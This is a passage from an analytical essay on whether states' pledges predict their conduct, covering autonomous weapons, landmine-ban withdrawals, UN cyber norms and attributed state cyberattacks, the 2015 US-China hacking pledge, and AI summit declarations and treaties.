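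The panel also did not tie the Kargu-2 to a specific strike, since it wrote that piloted drones "or" the autonomous weapons had attacked the convoys. It described how the weapons were programmed but not which mode the crews used that day, and it did not attribute any particular death to a Kargu-2. Wreckage can identify a drone's model, but only its software logs or its crew's account could show which mode it was in, and neither is public. Fleck nevertheless writes that autonomous weapons "have been used in conflict zones like Ukraine and Libya", treating their autonomous use in Libya as settled.

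The missing detail matters because Türkiye told the UN in 2022 that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable and conflicted with humanitarian law, and that commanders and operators must be involved in life-and-death decisions. The Kargu-2 is consistent with that statement if STM is right, but if the drones found their own targets, Türkiye had supplied a weapon of the kind it later condemned. Even then, the case would provide little evidence about whether such statements predict what states do, because the fighting took place two years before the statement.

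### Britain's warnings and its silence

Britain is among the twelve opponents of a binding instrument, but in September 2024 its prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the UN General Assembly that AI was "being deployed for military use without agreed rules" and promised that Britain would lead again. A year later, 42 states backed negotiations, including France, Germany and fourteen other NATO members, but not Britain. Article 36, a British campaign group, finds Britain's absence striking after Starmer's speech, because signing a joint statement requires very little of a government.

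The government gives two main reasons for its position. The first is that humanitarian law already provides a robust framework for these weapons, as ministers told a House of Lords committee in 2024. The second is that it prefers to work through the CCW. A defence minister told Parliament in October 2024, when asked whether the government supported a treaty, that Britain was "working constructively and proactively" to help the expert group write the elements of an instrument. In May 2025 Britain helped lead a joint statement that called the CCW the best chance of progress. Article 36 thinks the statement was meant to keep states from discussing the subject in New York, where no single government has a veto.

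These reasons explain why Britain would refuse a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, but not why it declined to support negotiations inside the CCW, the forum it had just praised. Its silence did not necessarily mean opposition, though, and Britain later joined France and Germany in proposing to negotiate an instrument whose legal status would be left open.

Starmer's speech does not clearly contradict any of this either. He asked for agreed rules, which need not be binding. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy also rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Anyone who took the speech as a sign that Britain would back a treaty was wrong, but could have avoided the mistake by checking the existing list of opponents.

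Votes on the 2024 UN resolution do not always show which states oppose a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch lists every state that voted against the resolution or abstained. Of the twelve states that oppose a binding instrument, three voted against the resolution, four abstained, and five, including Britain, did neither.

### Whether the states that left the landmine ban also resist these rules

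The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty have mixed records on autonomous weapons. If a government that gives up one weapons commitment is generally less willing to accept such limits, all five should be reluctant to accept limits on autonomous weapons too.

| State | Listed as opposing a binding instrument | 2024 UN resolution | Among the 42 states in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes | Abstained | No |
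| Latvia | No | Abstained | No |
| Lithuania | No | Abstained | No |
| Poland | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Finland | No | Neither opposed nor abstained | Yes |

These governments abstained in 2024 and announced their plans to leave the landmine ban in 2025. Ten parties to the ban opposed the 2024 resolution or abstained: the four in the table, Ukraine, Belarus, Fiji, Nicaragua, Romania and Türkiye. Within about a year, four of the ten had given notice of withdrawal and Ukraine had declared its suspension. Of the other 156 parties, only Finland left. A prediction in December 2024 that all ten would abandon the ban would have been right about five and missed Finland.

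Location would have predicted the withdrawals better than the vote, since six of the seven parties that felt threatened by Russia across a border left the mine treaty or claimed a suspension. The fear that made mines attractive probably also made these governments wary of limits on drones, so the vote adds little once we know where the states are. The match between the vote and the withdrawals is also weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because anyone could have found it by searching afterward.

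The result for the list of opponents depends heavily on single cases. Six of the 166 parties to the landmine ban were on that list, and two of those six were among the five states that left the treaty. If the six were scattered at random among the parties, the chance of finding at least two among the five leavers would be about 1%. If the monitors had counted Estonia as undecided, there would be one match instead of two, and the chance of at least one would be about 14%. The five decisions were also not independent, because the Baltic states and Poland recommended withdrawal together.

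Finland is the clearest exception. It left the landmine ban for defence reasons while supporting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the two decisions were consistent. Finland knew what it would lose by not having mines in a war with Russia. The draft rules on autonomous weapons had not yet forbidden anything its army had asked for.

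## Can anyone see a breach? Rules for state behaviour in cyberspace

When a drone destroys a vehicle, outsiders can usually tell whose army flew the drone, though they may not know whether a person chose the target. After a cyberattack, they may not even know who was responsible. Governments have still agreed on rules for state behaviour in cyberspace, and several that helped write the rules have since been accused of breaking them.

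### Eleven norms and a qualifying phrase

In June 2015 the UN cyber expert group, with members from 20 states including China, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists them. For example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online, should help a country whose infrastructure is under attack, and should not harm other countries' computer emergency teams.

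The best-known norm is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support online activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure", such as power and water systems, or otherwise impairs the services it provides to the public. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*, the United States had promoted norms on infrastructure and got them into the text.

The word "peacetime" does not appear in this norm, although summaries often describe it as a ban on such attacks in peacetime. It covers state activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts added that the norms do not prohibit anything the law allows. Read strictly, it therefore forbids only what was already illegal, much as China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons would. The summary at the front of the same report omits the phrase about international law, so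 someone who read only the summary would think states had promised more than they had.

The experts defended the norms mainly on security grounds, saying the norms would reduce risks to peace and help prevent conflict. They also gave moral reasons, appealing to the "common good of mankind" and mentioning possible harm to citizens. They made a claim about prediction too, writing that norms "allow the international community to assess the activities and intentions of States". The equivalent sentence in the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) mentions activities but not intentions.

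### Attacks after the agreement

The United Nations' *OEWG Zero Draft* (2021) recalls that all UN members agreed by consensus, in General Assembly resolution 70/237, to be guided by the 2015 norms. The Assembly adopted that resolution on 23 December 2015, the same day that intruders took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened the circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Ukraine blamed Russia almost immediately. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this attack and several others.

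Russia denied responsibility. A state at war may lawfully attack parts of an enemy's power grid that serve a military purpose, if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Russia could not easily have used that defence, because it also denied that it was a party to the war in eastern Ukraine.

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more damage. The malware reached its first victims through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread well beyond Ukraine, hitting companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies attributed the attack to the Russian military, and the White House called it "reckless and indiscriminate". The Kremlin's spokesman called the charge groundless and part of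 a Russophobic campaign. The norm covers only intentional damage, and Russia's military probably did not intend much of the harm outside Ukraine.

In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft had named Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies and had kept some of that access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that China wanted to be able to disrupt these services during a crisis or war. China called the accusation disinformation, and its cybersecurity agency published reports claiming that the United States had invented the group. In April 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, in terms that the Americans present took as an indirect admission.

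The intruders had apparently damaged nothing, so on a strict reading they did not breach the infrastructure norm. Yet hidden access to a rival's water supply is better evidence of a state's intentions than almost anything its diplomats could say. The experts hoped that intentions could be assessed, but the norm does not cover the conduct that would be most useful for assessing them.

Western states and their partners also face accusations. The best-known operation, the Stuxnet malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, predates the norms. States accused since 2015 include the United States and Israel, which both had experts in the group.

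| Operation | Accused state | Who made the accusation | Reply | Known damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, 2015 | Russia | Ukraine within days, American prosecutors after almost five years | Denial | Power cut of up to six hours |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | Ukraine within days, Britain and the United States after almost eight months | Denial | Billions of dollars |
| Malware in Russia's power grid, reported in 2019 | United States | The New York Times, citing officials | President Trump called the story untrue | None |
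| Iran's petrol stations, 2023 | Israel | Iran | No acknowledgement | Most stations disrupted |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | China | The United States and allies | Denial in public | None |
| Caracas blackout, January 2026 | United States | American press, citing officials | Trump credited American expertise | Part of the city without power |

The American operation reported in 2019 closely resembles Volt Typhoon, since both placed malware or access in a rival's infrastructure for possible later use. The Caracas attack differs from both because a president came close to claiming it. The attack accompanied the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, so secrecy no longer had much value.

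None of the six cases supports the idea that agreeing to the norms predicted restraint, but a list of accusations leaves out the governments that held back. Ten years after the norms were agreed, RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* described persistent state-linked operations as a broad pattern, which at least rules out the view that breaches are rare accidents.

### How investigators decide who did it

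To attribute an attack, investigators have to trace it to particular machines, connect those machines to a group of people, and then connect that group to a government. Each step is less certain than the one before, and showing that a state broke a promise to another state depends on the last one.

FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for other companies, explained its method in *Redline Drawn* (2016). Its analysts compared the tools intruders used, the hours they worked, the language settings in their software and the kind of data they looked for. No single clue was enough, so the analysts gathered evidence until separate intrusions looked like the work of one group. Intruders can plant such clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces pointing to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged six Russian military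 intelligence officers with the attack.

FireEye believed that the 72 groups it was tracking worked in China or in China's interests, but it doubted that the government directed them all to the same degree. Some were soldiers, and others were contractors, criminals or patriotic volunteers whose activity could look the same during a territorial dispute.

The 2015 norms make accusations harder to press. The UN cyber expert group warned that showing an attack came from a country's networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations "should be substantiated". This is reasonable because investigators can be wrong, but it also helps guilty governments, since the best evidence often comes from intelligence that the victim will not publish. China was already using this argument in 2013, when a report traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese military unit and a foreign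 ministry spokesman called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional".

A rough calculation shows how these uncertainties weaken a promise. Suppose a victim has a 70% chance of noticing an intrusion, investigators have a 70% chance of tracing it to a group and a 60% chance of tying that group to a government, and other governments have a 50% chance of agreeing that it broke a norm. The chance of all four is about 15%. If the state would lose 30 points when all four happen, the expected penalty is about 4.4 points, so any larger gain makes the intrusion worthwhile.

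A low chance of detection also makes a clean record less informative. Suppose an observer thinks a state is equally likely to keep its promise or break it once. If a breach has a 15% chance of coming to light, a year without a proven breach raises the observer's estimate that the state is keeping its promise from 50% to about 54%. If that chance were 90%, the estimate would rise to 91%.

Secrecy is only part of the problem. Investigators have become good at identifying who is behind the largest attacks, and the damage from NotPetya was obvious to its victims. Russia's military still attacked the Viasat satellite network about an hour before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the EU, Britain and the United States attributed the attack to Russia within three months. Earlier sanctions on the GRU and criminal charges against officers unlikely to visit the United States evidently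 did not deter it, especially when Russia was about to start a war that would bring far heavier sanctions anyway.

### The pledge that companies could measure

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their government would not hack computers to steal intellectual property for the commercial benefit of its companies, or knowingly help others do so. Their promise is a better test than the infrastructure norm because it involved only two governments, it was made on a specific date, and security companies had already been counting Chinese intrusions for years.

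The American case for the pledge was partly moral. When prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with economic espionage in May 2014, Attorney General Eric Holder spoke of "the integrity of fair competition". American officials accepted that states spy on each other's governments but thought it wrong to steal designs to help a company. Many in China saw this distinction as self-serving. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, the state-run Global Times accused the United States of hypocrisy.

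FireEye identified 262 break-ins by the 72 groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. Its monthly count of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The number of active groups also fell, from 60 or 70 in 2013 to the 13 that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. A Reuters article, published by Fortune as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), concluded that China appeared to be keeping its word.

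The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met, which complicates this conclusion. Activity dropped again just before Xi's visit, perhaps because China wanted to avoid embarrassing headlines. FireEye concluded that the agreement was one point in a series of changes already under way for years. States that accepted the IMF's rule on currency payments had likewise improved their conduct before they signed.

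| Explanation | What should follow if it is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge changed China's conduct | The fall begins after September 2015 | It began in mid-2014 |
| China feared punishment | The fall follows threats | It began around the time of the May 2014 charges, and activity dropped again when reports of sanctions appeared in 2015 |
| Xi reorganised the military and curbed freelance hacking | Military groups stop, and others may replace them | The groups changed at different times, and prosecutors later charged hackers linked to China's civilian intelligence service |
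| The hackers hid better | Investigators later find intrusions from the quiet period | They found at least one major campaign |

The threat of punishment best fits the timing of the fall in hacking. In May 2014 the United States charged foreign officials with commercial hacking for the first time. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers, and by September newspapers were reporting that the administration had begun to prepare sanctions on Chinese companies and individuals. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, who then ran FireEye, listed this threat among the causes. If he was right, the threat helped bring about both the pledge and the fall in hacking, and the words of the pledge may have added little.

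Military reform is harder to date. Xi had been attacking the private use of state resources since early 2013, which could have stopped officers from hacking for paying customers. But the main reorganisation of military cyber units came on 31 December 2015, after most of the decline had happened.

Some of the fall may not have been real. The blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that FireEye's figures might rise as companies discovered old break-ins, and that the report did not show where the decline had occurred. Late discovery is a strong objection to the figures for early 2016, because victims often took months to notice an intruder, but it can't explain a fall that started two years before the count.

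FireEye's finances suggest that the fall was at least partly real. The company sells protection from hackers, so it has a reason to exaggerate the threat, yet it published figures showing a decline. Later in 2016 it cut its full-year revenue forecast from $780–810 million to $716–728 million, partly because its investigations had become smaller and shorter, according to IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs*. However, its income would also have fallen if intruders had become better at hiding, so this evidence cannot distinguish fewer attacks from attacks that were better hidden.

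The pledge's wording also made breaches hard to identify. After it took effect, FireEye saw one group collect files on navigational software at an American technology company and others enter the networks of semiconductor manufacturers. Navigation technology is useful to both armies and exporters. The pledge banned stealing it for a company but not for the army, and FireEye could not tell which had happened without knowing what was done with the data afterwards. A senior American official told reporters that the government was still assessing whether China was complying fully.

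### When the theft came back

In October 2017 the two governments confirmed that they would continue to implement the 2015 pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that China was still supporting intrusions into American companies. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December prosecutors charged two men who, they said, had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in at least a dozen countries. China's foreign ministry called the accusations slander.

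The American findings deserve somewhat less weight because the Trade Representative's report was the legal basis for tariffs that the administration wanted to impose. The criminal charges are better evidence because they named people, methods and victims, although the defendants never stood trial. According to the charges, since about 2014 the group had been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and using that access to reach those firms. The campaign therefore continued through the months when FireEye's count was collapsing, which supports the view that some Chinese theft had become harder to see.

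The official statements gave no warning of the change, because both governments repeated them five months before the American finding. The threat of punishment would have been a better guide. Once the United States was preparing tariffs anyway, China had less to gain by holding back, and hackers in the intelligence service had already taken over work that soldiers used to do. The pledge probably did help China end a dispute without admitting anything, since it let Xi promise to stop conduct that China had always denied.

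### What the incident datasets can show

Researchers have tried to look beyond single cases by collecting incidents systematically. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute data, started by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, covers publicly known operations between pairs of rival states and records the attacker, target, method, purpose and severity of each. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a consortium of European research institutes, covers a wider set of incidents with a political dimension. It also records who made each accusation and on what basis, which makes it more useful for studying attribution.

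These collections help correct impressions formed from famous attacks. In an early study of the years 2001 to 2011, Valeriano and Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals had engaged in cyber conflict, and that most of it was minor. That restraint came before the 2015 norms, so the norms can't have caused it. States may have agreed to the norms partly because most governments already behaved that way, in which case the agreement worked by screening.

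Datasets of cyber operations include only those that have been discovered, and these are not a random sample. Suppose two states each carry out 100 operations. One attacks companies in open societies, where security firms publish what they find, and 40 of its operations become known. The other attacks closed states, which say little about their losses, and only 10 become known. The first state would look four times as aggressive as the second. American and Israeli operations are probably undercounted for this reason, though nobody knows by how much.

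Trends can mislead in the same way. If a state cuts its operations from 100 to 60 a year while investigators improve from finding 20% of them to finding 40%, the recorded number rises from 20 to 24. An observer would conclude that a new promise had failed, even though the state had cut its operations by 40%.

Neither dataset can directly measure how often states keep the norms, because that would require knowing how many times each government could have attacked a power grid but chose not to. The data are more useful for comparing the same state's attacks on different targets. If a government's known attacks on hospitals and power companies fell after 2015 while its known attacks on ministries did not, better detection would be an unlikely explanation, and the infrastructure norm would be a serious one.

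### What diplomats have built since

A UN working group open to all member states continued the expert group's work, and in July 2025 it reaffirmed the 11 norms by consensus. The agreed text leaves open almost every question whose answer would make a breach easier to recognise.

El Salvador regretted that the new report dropped the previous year's list of critical sectors, which named health, maritime transport, aviation, finance, energy and water, according to the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). The final text leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. Australia and Brazil both wanted the text to say more about how international law applies. Australia particularly regretted that it did not mention human rights law, while Brazil was mainly concerned with humanitarian law. Cuba objected to applying humanitarian law to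 cyberspace at all, arguing that this would tacitly accept armed conflict there. The infrastructure norm depends on what international law forbids, so this disagreement leaves the norm unsettled. A speaker from the German Council on Foreign Relations told the working group that there was "a huge gap" in carrying out the infrastructure norms, according to a United Nations transcript.

The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* explains that it will work in five-year cycles and decide by consensus, which gives every state a veto. Any state can also bar an outside organisation without giving a reason, and states barred 50 of the first 92 applicants. Many of those barred were network operators, researchers and others who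 investigate attacks, so governments are excluding some of the people best placed to say when a norm has been broken. Two smaller groups on threats and training, which may hear more from outside experts, first meet on 7–11 December 2026.

NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the July session. Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons, a difference that is hard to explain by principle. Nothing in its record in Ukraine suggests that its call for binding cyber rules reflects restraint. Asking for stricter law is a weak guide to a state's conduct here, as it is for the states that first asked for a ban on autonomous weapons.

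Russia has already obtained one binding text, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which it proposed and the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. The treaty requires states to criminalise acts such as hacking and online fraud, and to share electronic evidence. Ninety-six countries have signed it, but it has only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to take effect, according to *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026). The United States has not signed. After the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, the State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

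A government can sign the UN cybercrime convention in good conscience and go on hacking its rivals, because the treaty deals mainly with criminals and gives governments new powers to pursue them. A signature therefore reveals little about how a state will behave. Russia, China, Iran, North Korea, Britain and the EU all signed on the first day, according to the UN's official list of signatures, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*. North Korea signed eight months after the FBI had accused it of stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Germany, Canada, Norway and India followed in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

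The three parties, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all rejected the clause that lets another party take a dispute about the treaty to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images shared without consent, citing Islamic law and national values. The Mine Ban Treaty allowed no such exceptions, so when a state ratified it, other governments knew much more about what that state had accepted.

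Russia has not ratified the convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* (2026) reported in August that the government would send it to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations. Russia had originally wanted a treaty that also covered extremism and subversion. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes how Russia and China are now proposing an additional protocol before the convention is in force. Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and statements about history, while China's would criminalise the deliberate spread of false information using AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and states will consider in January 2027 whether to negotiate. Russia's drafts have consistently shown that it wants to use such a treaty to police speech. Neither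 the convention nor the proposed protocol would give other states a better way to prove who had attacked a power grid.

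## Do declarations on AI become law? Summits, military pledges and the first AI treaty

States that join the UN cybercrime convention will have to pass laws, but most of what governments have agreed about AI does not oblige them to do anything. An observer therefore has to look for laws, institutions and military rules that they adopted without being required to. The texts to check are the declarations from the AI summits, the pledges on military AI, and a Council of Europe treaty, the first binding international agreement on AI.

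### Who signed at the four summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The three governments with the most at stake have since signed some summit declarations and not others.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed |
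| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The moral vocabulary changed too. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments mostly spoke of safety. The Paris text was titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and Planet" (Kirton, *G7 AI Governance*, 2025). At New Delhi, the first of the summits held in the Global South, governments invoked the principle of "welfare for all, happiness of all" (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026).

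Some reports said 88 countries signed the New Delhi declaration, but the list in ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) includes the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Russia also signed, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined later. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Because the United States, China and Russia could all sign it and none of them could break it, an observer can learn almost nothing about any of them from their signatures.

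The American delegation to the Paris summit, led by Vice President JD Vance, would not endorse the statement, and Vance used his speech to attack Europe's "excessive" regulation of technology, Worldcrunch reported. The British government also refused, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

A year after Paris, both governments signed the New Delhi declaration, even though it also called for all of humanity to share the benefits of AI. If talk of inclusion had been the real obstacle in Paris, it would probably have been one in New Delhi too. The Trump administration was three weeks old at the time of the Paris summit, and refusing to sign was an easy way to show European governments that it disapproved of their rules.

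### What the signatories did at home

The clearest result of Bletchley was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute, meant to test advanced models and study their risks. Britain and the United States each announced one in the week of the summit, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada followed. In November 2024 nine of the 28 Bletchley countries and the EU launched a network of such bodies.

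The declaration did not necessarily produce the institutes. London and Washington had evidently decided on theirs before signing, and timed the announcements to the summit. The British and American signatures are therefore best read as screening, meaning that they identified states that already intended to act. The case for some influence is stronger for the countries that built institutes afterwards, since the summits gave them a model to copy and partners to work with.

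Britain and the United States later dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and said the institute would not work on bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* describes a wider shift in 2025, from safety towards innovation, sovereignty and competition.

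Government testing changed less than the names did. In August 2024, under President Biden, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Yet in June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to let the government review models before release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The review is voluntary, as it was under Biden, and looks for cybersecurity and national security risks. The refusal in Paris did not mean the end of government testing.

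The record on legislation is harder to credit to the summits.

- The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, more than two years before Bletchley. The act took effect in August 2024, and in November 2025 the Commission moved to delay parts of it.
- South Korea passed a general AI law seven months after hosting the second summit, and the law came into force in January 2026.
- Britain hosted the first summit and had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. The Labour Party had promised before the 2024 election to bind the companies that build the most powerful models.
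- China had regulated generative AI services in August 2023, three months before it signed at Bletchley.

These four show no pattern of stronger summit language leading to law. Two had already chosen their course, and the host that spoke most about catastrophe has passed the least legislation.

### Pledges on military AI

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and reissued it that November. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states affirmed that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible, and enhance international security", and agreed to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that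 behaves in unintended ways. The February draft also included a commitment to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version, which is the one states endorsed, left this out.

These are more definite than anything from the AI summits, but in the cases that are easiest to date, endorsers had adopted their rules before the declaration. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and revised its directive on autonomous weapons three weeks before launching the declaration. NATO's members agreed on principles of responsible use in 2021, and Britain published its policy in 2022. States that belong to the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already had a legal duty to review new weapons. For governments like these, the declaration described what they already did or were already supposed to do.

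Britain issued detailed instructions on AI to its armed forces and defence buyers in November 2024, a year after the declaration. The declaration called for this kind of act, but the instructions put Britain's own 2022 policy into practice. American procurement has since moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 the Department of War ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use", which leaves suppliers less room to impose limits. This does not breach the declaration, which mostly asks for compliance with law. The best evidence of whether the declaration changes behaviour would come from states that had no policy on military AI before they endorsed it. But each state decides what information about its implementation is "appropriate" to release, so outsiders have little to compare.

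Each conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced a text, but support for the texts has fallen. China endorsed the first, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024. The United States endorsed both but declined the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, the first that neither power endorsed, according to RSIS. The states that signed in A Coruña accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command, Waldersee reported. They also promised to share information about national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government could share nothing and still say it kept the promise.

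The list of endorsing states from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes 22 of the EU's 27 members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are missing. The first four also abstained on the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons and then left the landmine ban. They rely heavily on American protection against Russia, so they may be among the governments that delegates described as reluctant to sign because of tension between Washington and Europe. Or they may want few limits on weapons while Russia threatens them. Slovakia, whose government has been friendlier to Moscow, fits neither explanation well. In any case, the states that signed were, on the whole, in less danger than the Baltic states, rather than more concerned about responsibility.

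### A treaty about dignity that leaves out defence

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is more openly based on moral grounds than any other text discussed in this section. In the preamble, the signatories worry that some uses of AI may undermine "human dignity and individual autonomy" (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 7 obliges each party to take measures to respect both. The convention also requires measures on privacy, equality, transparency and accountability, and remedies for people whose rights an AI system harms.

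Article 3 then sets out where the obligations stop.

| Activity | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| A welfare office uses software to decide who gets benefits | Yes |
| A private bank uses AI to refuse loans | The state must address the risks, but chooses how |
| A laboratory develops a model that nobody can use yet | No, unless testing could interfere with rights |
| An intelligence service uses AI to sift phone records | The state need not apply it, though other international law still binds |
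| An army uses AI to choose targets | No |

The convention does not cover national defence, so a state could ratify this treaty on AI and human dignity and still buy any autonomous weapon without breaching it. The national security exemption is narrower, because exempt activities must still respect human rights law. Critics doubt that this condition will restrain anyone. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the exemption a blanket one. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, as calling the convention's principles "fraught with caveats".

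*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations that produced these gaps from interviews with participants. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies by default. The Biden administration had little legal authority over private firms, so the United States, with Britain, Canada and Japan, insisted that each state decide for itself, and it got its way.

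The two sides reversed positions on national security, which American officials wanted the treaty to cover. They reasoned that governments such as China's could then join only if they accepted limits on their security services, and that states that respect human rights should not exempt themselves on security grounds. This was an attempt to write a costly signal into the treaty, since only repressive governments would have had to give up something valuable to join. The EU had no mandate to agree, because its member states had insisted on keeping security out of the AI Act. With security excluded, the treaty cannot separate repressive governments from rights-respecting ones as the Americans intended.

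Hoxtell notes that company representatives largely stopped attending the plenary sessions after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023, because they had concluded that the treaty would not create new duties for them. Firms usually keep following a treaty that they expect to hurt them, so their absence is decent evidence that this one is shallow.

### One ratification in two years

By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May, according to the status table in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It will take effect roughly three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, have ratified it.

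The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs to take effect, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members, since the EU is not a member. Its 27 countries have not signed separately, because the EU signed for all of them. Unless that changes, the three must come from the Council's other 19 members. Fifteen of those have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified by October.

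Ratification was easy for the EU because the treaty required no new EU rules. In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU undertook to apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, which was already law. Hoxtell's interviewees confirmed that EU officials negotiated throughout with this in mind. The treaty might make the existing rules somewhat harder to repeal. But the Commission had moved to delay parts of the act six months before the EU ratified, and the treaty sets no date by which any rule must apply.

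The treaty's clause on private companies is more useful to an observer than the signatures. Each state must declare, when it signs or ratifies, whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. This choice could distinguish between governments much as the optional complaints clause in the torture convention did, but most signatories have not yet made it.

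The United States signed the AI convention on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified it. One of Hoxtell's interviewees thought ratification under Trump highly unlikely, though this is the interviewee's judgement and not a position the administration has announced. In January 2026 Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). One was the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The AI convention was not on the list, but this is no sign of support, because the review behind the order covered treaties to which the United States is a party, and it is not a party to this one.

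### Scoring the G7's promises

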